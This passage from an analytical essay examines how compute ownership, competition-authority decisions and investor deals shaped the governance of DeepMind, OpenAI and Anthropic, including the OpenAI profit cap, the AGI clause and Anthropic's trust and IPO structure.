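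If McCandlish is right, Anthropic has methods that its rivals lack but could copy, which is the kind of lead Hanson expected leaks to reduce. The kind of lead Yudkowsky described would be harder to copy, because a rival would also need the model that does the research. To find out which kind Anthropic has, someone would have to investigate OpenAI and Google with similar access and compare the results.

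### Who has the computers

Rivals can copy a method only if they have the compute to use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The table lists these estimates alongside the score of a leading model from each developer.

| Developer | Compute in use, in thousands of H100s | 90% range | Epoch index score, first half of 2026 |
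|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | 161.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 | 148.9 |

Anthropic matched OpenAI's score with about two-thirds of the compute, and DeepMind scored lower than Anthropic but probably used more compute, so an advantage of this size doesn't guarantee first place. Compute seems to matter more for which developers can compete at all, since even SpaceXAI was using the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s, far more than any university or small company has.

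Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* says that around three-quarters of Google's compute came from chips the company designed. The other four rely mostly on Nvidia chips.

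OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with the highest-scoring models, own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest. The largest owner of computing power has not had the highest-scoring model for most of the past two years. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct rival, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Hanson thought that depending on suppliers in this way reduces a winner's margin, because the suppliers share the gains.

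This pattern looks much more like shared dominance than a lead held by one firm. A single leader could set terms for everyone, including the other large companies. When a few companies share dominance, each has to take the others into account, but everyone else still has to deal with at least one of them. As Marciniak points out, customers may be able to choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

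Shared dominance offers real protection against a dictator, because if one developer tried to seize power, its rivals would have similar technology and good reason to resist. It gives a small company or a university much less protection, since a few suppliers can all raise prices or refuse the same customers without agreeing to do so. The number of dominant developers can also fall below five.

OpenAI and Anthropic may come to use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch estimates that the two had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably had less than half. If the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will grow by a third each year, reaching 36% after two years and 84% after five.

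Epoch presents this as an illustration and expects the two companies' growth to slow as they run out of share to take from others. For them to keep quadrupling after that, global spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. For now, this narrows the gap between the two leaders and widens their lead over everyone else.

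### What competition authorities found

The FTC staff's January 2025 report examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff worried about access to chips and the cost of switching suppliers, and also that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and commercial information that nobody else could. This complicates Hanson's argument about leaks, because information that reaches only an investor helps a company that is already among the most powerful, rather than helping the whole field catch up.

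Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at five deals, and didn't block any of them.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft's small investment gave it too little influence to count as a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Hiring nearly all of Inflection's team did count as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to matter much |
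| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but had not since moved to outright control |

The authority assessed whether a deal would harm competition only in the Inflection case. In the others, it decided that it had no power to investigate further, so those decisions provide little evidence about whether the partnerships were harmless. Anthropic's sales have grown enormously since 2024, and a new deal of the same kind could easily be large enough to qualify for investigation.

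Merger law is also poorly suited to addressing shared dominance. Regulators assess whether one company has gained influence over another, usually one deal at a time. A cloud company could hold small stakes in several developers, supply most of their compute and sell their models without being found to have gained influence over any of them.

The British authority can also investigate a whole market, which fits the problem better. In July 2025 it finished an inquiry into cloud computing, which found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British customers' spending. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving both companies a special legal status, which would let it impose rules on them without first finding that a merger had occurred.

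## Whether conditions on investors survive the need for money

Competition authorities have mostly not intervened in the big AI partnerships, so the limits on investors come largely from contracts and company rules that developers and investors agreed on. Those limits have to survive many rounds of fundraising, and a new investor can ask to change terms that an earlier one accepted. Even if each round had only a 10% chance of removing a particular limit, that limit would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds.

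### How much money developers came to need

| Date | Who needed the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Goertzel's nonprofit, appealing to donors | $80,000 |
| 2014 | DeepMind, selling itself to Google | $500 million |
| 2019 | OpenAI, from Microsoft | $1 billion |
| 2023 | Anthropic, from Amazon | $4 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, from a group of investors | $122 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, from its stock-market offering | about $81 billion |

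Anthropic's offering raised about a million times what Goertzel had asked for 22 years earlier. The figure for the offering comes from the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the 2026 figure for OpenAI comes from Your AI Reference (2026).

OpenAI needs new money because it spends far more than it earns. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. At that rate, the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019 would cover about eight days of losses, and the $122 billion would cover less than three years.

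Anthropic was in a much stronger position when it sold shares. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131.7 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the document Anthropic had to file with US regulators before its offering. But thezvi also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can probably pay for these only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.

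DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to limit what their funders could do.

| | DeepMind and Google | OpenAI and Microsoft | Anthropic and its investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | No military use, and an ethics board | Nonprofit control, capped returns, and no rights to AGI for Microsoft | A trust, independent of investors, chooses most of the board |
| Who could enforce it | Founders who now worked for Google | The nonprofit's board and two state attorneys general | The trustees, the company and large groups of stockholders |
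| What happened | Google kept full control | The cap and the AGI clause went, but the nonprofit kept control | The trust kept its powers, and the founders gained new ones |

### DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on two conditions. Google was not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and an ethics board was to oversee how Google used it. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders know these terms mainly from what the founders said later.

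Google never named the members of the ethics board. Musk hosted one of its early meetings at SpaceX in 2015 and came away thinking the board was a sham, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023).

DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more independence. They proposed several arrangements, including a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

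By then DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could resign, but the designs, the weights and the computers would stay with Google. They might have been able to sue over the sale agreement, but that would have meant suing their employer.

A smaller promise had already failed in the same way. In 2016, DeepMind set up a panel of outside reviewers to monitor its work with British hospitals. Two years later, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health team, and the panel closed.

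The history of the military condition is less clear. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The staff had obtained, for a while, a company-wide rule much like the one DeepMind had negotiated.

Google removed that rule in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post announcing the new policy, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. About 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter the year before asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time magazine.

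None of this proves that Google broke the 2014 terms, which covered only DeepMind's technology. But an owner can make a condition on one team's work hard to apply by reorganising the team. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, and it's now hard to say which technology is DeepMind's.

Having one rich owner spared DeepMind from fundraising. Google covered its losses for years and let it give away its predictions of protein structures, which an investor who wanted quick returns might not have allowed. The founders' safeguards, however, lasted only as long as Google wanted to keep them.

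### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's safeguards looked stronger because Microsoft didn't own the company and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive or declare that AGI had been achieved without any investor's approval.

The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public did. Legally, the arrangement worked as the founders had planned.

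Three days later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft and welcomed anyone who wanted to go with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Besides loyalty, they had a financial reason, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and owned the computers they ran on, so it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI itself.

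The board took Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. Microsoft could affect the outcome without a vote because its licence, computers and job offers gave the staff somewhere to go. If they had gone, the directors would have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

The directors explained very little at the time, and many employees thought they had made a bad decision, so this was not simply a victory for an investor over a safety-minded board. But a board that can act only when its staff agree provides much less protection than OpenAI's documents implied, particularly when the staff own shares.

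### How the profit cap disappeared

Investors also pressed OpenAI to loosen the cap on their returns. According to The Economist, OpenAI agreed in 2023 to let the cap rise by 20% a year starting in 2025, a rate that would double it about every four years.

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that reportedly let them ask for it back if the company did not change its structure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

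OpenAI originally wanted to go further. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf and could have sued to stop it.

OpenAI finished the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It has ordinary shares, with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they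 are largely supervising themselves.

The end of the cap matters most if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable. Under a simplified version of the old cap, investors would have received roughly the first $250 billion that OpenAI paid out, and the nonprofit everything after that. The nonprofit now gets 26% of every payment.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
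|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new terms than the old ones only if the total stays below about $338 billion. This comparison leaves out the rising cap, new shares that dilute the foundation, and its right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Still, the foundation gave up the most in the case OpenAI's founders had designed the cap for, in which AGI made investors extremely rich.

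State officials preserved the nonprofit's control but allowed OpenAI to remove the cap on investors' returns. Unlike OpenAI's directors, those officials did not need the company's next investment to go through. That difference probably explains which safeguard survived better than the wording of either safeguard does.

Musk had less success when he sued OpenAI's leaders, accusing them of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In May 2026 the jury found that he had brought his claims too late, and it did not decide their merits. The verdict suggests that a donor who relies on the courts has to act quickly, perhaps before anyone knows how a restructuring will turn out.

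### What became of the AGI clause

The AGI clause changed in two steps, which the companies described in joint announcements.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Excluded AGI | Exclusive until AGI; covers models and products through 2032, even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel has to agree | No longer affects payments |
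| OpenAI's cloud suppliers | Only Microsoft at first; from January 2025, Microsoft could match rival offers | Microsoft loses the right to match offers, but OpenAI promises to buy $250 billion of its services | OpenAI can serve customers on any cloud, though its products normally appear on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total limit |

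The October 2025 terms greatly weakened the clause. OpenAI's board could no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI, because a panel now had to agree. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products after AGI, subject to safety limits. Only its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* give the April terms in nearly identical words. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, so Microsoft can know what it is owed without determining whether AGI has arrived, as Quartz (2026) points out. Quartz also reports that the rate stays at 20% of revenue, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft keeps its 27% stake.

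Both companies had a good business reason to want this, since neither could plan around a contract that might change overnight because of a disputed definition. But the clause was also OpenAI's only contractual means of keeping its most powerful technology from its largest investor. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft will have a right to use it for another three years.

### What Anthropic promised

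Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, put no limit on investors' returns when they designed Anthropic and focused on who would choose its directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust was to elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

Anthropic wanted to be able to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, so it let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required would rise as the trust gained power. The company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can also enforce the trust agreement, but the public, for whose benefit the trust exists, has no obvious way to do so.

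Amazon accepted this arrangement when it invested in 2023. In return for its money, Amazon and its customers got preferred access to Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*. Amazon invested another $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and promised up to $20 billion more.

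Amazon and Google made these investments through notes, which are loans they could exchange for shares. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts the exchange price at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the offering price of $83, those shares were worth roughly 40 and 16 times what the investors had paid. Amazon and Google made these gains even though Anthropic gave them no votes. Microsoft's return on its first investment in OpenAI was capped at 20 times the amount invested. The same cap at Anthropic would have cut the return on the $2.09 shares by about half.

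Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon held 14.7% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.7%. Amazon would have 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it chose to keep a limit on its ownership. A company that sells cloud services to many AI developers may not mind going without votes, since holding them could draw scrutiny from competition authorities.

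### How much the trust can do

The trust has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but in October 2026, while the company was preparing its offering, one of those four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust would therefore have a majority only if the trustees filled the empty seat.

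The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to find directors willing to do it, elect them in place of any who refused, and wait for the new board to vote. Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trustees, whose role until then is mostly advisory, some time to act.

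Who the trustees are matters a great deal because they choose their own successors, so a group's independence or complacency can last. Lichtenberg lists four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. The four are distinguished and have little reason to fear Amazon, but none built a career in AI safety. thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but doubts that they are an AI safety body.

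Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a report that first appeared in The Wall Street Journal, called the trust opaque. Before the offering, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors. Outsiders will find it hard to rely on a safeguard they can't read, even if its terms turn out to be good.

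### What the stock-market offering changed

Founders usually lose some control when their company sells shares to the public. Anthropic's founders instead gained formal power in the offering, because they had not had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can now direct the share that carries 50.1% of the stockholders' vote.

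The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic told investors these seven people are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warned that their decisions might conflict with the company's financial interests. In that sense, the company kept its promise about investors even while raising more money than any company ever had in a first offering.

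The founders' power doesn't end as soon as they leave. The company cancels the share only after the group has had too few members for 90 days and another 450 days have passed, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The board will then split into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A hostile buyer would have to win elections in more than one year to replace the directors stockholders choose, and the trust would still elect the majority.

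These rules protect the company from investors much better than they protect the trust from the founders. thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, voting together, to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters, roughly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They may well vote conscientiously, but they work for the people the trust is supposed to supervise.

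The Standard reports that because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, treats it as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The independent trust's power to elect directors therefore led to one of the founders having a larger part in choosing them than the usual rules would have allowed.

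No conflict between the trust and the founders has yet become public. The trustees may be influencing decisions quietly, or they may never have disagreed with the founders about anything important. OpenAI's board also looked powerful for years, until it dismissed Altman and met resistance. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees now have shares that trade every day, so if the trustees tried to replace the company's leaders over a safety dispute that threatened the share price, they could meet the same resistance.

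### Pressure without votes

An investor who can't vote can still attach conditions to the next payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic missed a target because it delayed a model for six months of safety tests, Google could withhold the money without having to object to the tests.

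Anthropic is less exposed to this than it used to be. Google bought $10 billion of shares alongside the offering, which left only $10 billion available under the agreement (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale, so it could do without Google's last $10 billion. Raising a large sum at once can make a developer less dependent on whoever offers it money next.

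Debt can also give Anthropic a strong reason to grow, even if the lender never tells it how to run its business. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, has offered up to $42 billion of financing for the rent on its chips. The interest is 9% a year, and Anthropic can let it build up instead of paying cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for eight years, it would owe about $84 billion. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November, so it is now a supplier, a possible lender and a shareholder.

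Investors may also affect what a company is willing to say. thezvi complains that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of making AI do what people want as fairly ordinary, and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that people who write for investors begin to think like them. But Anthropic also told investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose, and The Standard reports that it warned AI could kill up to 8 billion people. Few companies include such warnings in a document meant to sell shares. If Anthropic later delays a product, they will help it defend the delay to angry shareholders.

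### When new terms reduce exclusive control

OpenAI's supporters can fairly reply that contract changes do not always weaken the public's protection. Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI gave up its profit cap and its AGI clause, but Microsoft also gave up its exclusive licence and its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier. Anyone who mainly fears that one company will hold the sole rights to AGI has reason to prefer the newer terms.

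OpenAI's need for money helped end Microsoft's exclusive licence. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to use Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion, while OpenAI planned to buy a large amount of capacity on Amazon's chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, and two months later it accepted a non-exclusive licence. Neither company has said that Amazon's money caused the change, but it very likely played a part.

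New investors dislike any term that reduces what their money can earn or buy, such as a cap on returns or another investor's exclusive right. A company that needs money therefore gives up safeguards and exclusive rights for much the same reason. Limits that take very little from the next investor, such as a trust's right to choose directors in a company whose value is rising fast, are more likely to survive.

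The AGI clause is harder to judge by this standard. If it had worked as written, Microsoft would have had no access to AGI. That would have given a nonprofit's board more control, but only OpenAI would have had the technology. Under the 2026 terms, at least two companies will have it, but OpenAI would find it harder to restrict access to a dangerous system because Microsoft has a right to the models through 2032.

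Exclusive terms can return in a new form. Amazon's deal made it the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. This right is much narrower than Microsoft's was, and OpenAI can still sell its other products elsewhere. But a developer with several partners can end up giving each of them exclusive rights to some part of its business.

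DeepMind got none of these benefits. Google already owned the whole company, so no second investor could bargain for a share of the rights.

### Whether several funders protect a developer better than one

A funder that supplies all of a developer's money and compute can stop the work by refusing to provide them. If five funders supply equal parts, losing one removes only a fifth, and the other four may be glad to make up the difference. Anthropic has gone a long way toward spreading its funding across several investors. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in it and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported. Google was one of seven technology companies that together bought $26 billion of shares alongside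 the offering.

Competition among funders helps most when they want conflicting things. Neither Amazon nor Google wants the other to have sole rights to Claude, so each has a reason to resist the other's demands for exclusivity. A developer can use that rivalry to keep its technology on several clouds and avoid giving its investors votes.

Having several funders helps much less when they all want the same thing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom all earn money when developers buy more compute, so they would all lose some if a developer paused training for a year. None would have an obvious reason to offer that developer better terms. A lab might find it easier to slow down with one unusually patient funder than with five impatient ones.

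The funders also overlap. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic while renting computers to OpenAI. Each developer therefore has several possible sources of money, but if it refuses a demand they all make, it can't turn to a completely separate group of suppliers. Public shareholders are the largest alternative, and they have bought Anthropic shares that carry very little control. But they did so when the company was growing fast, and they might want more control over a developer that needed to raise $100 billion after a bad year.
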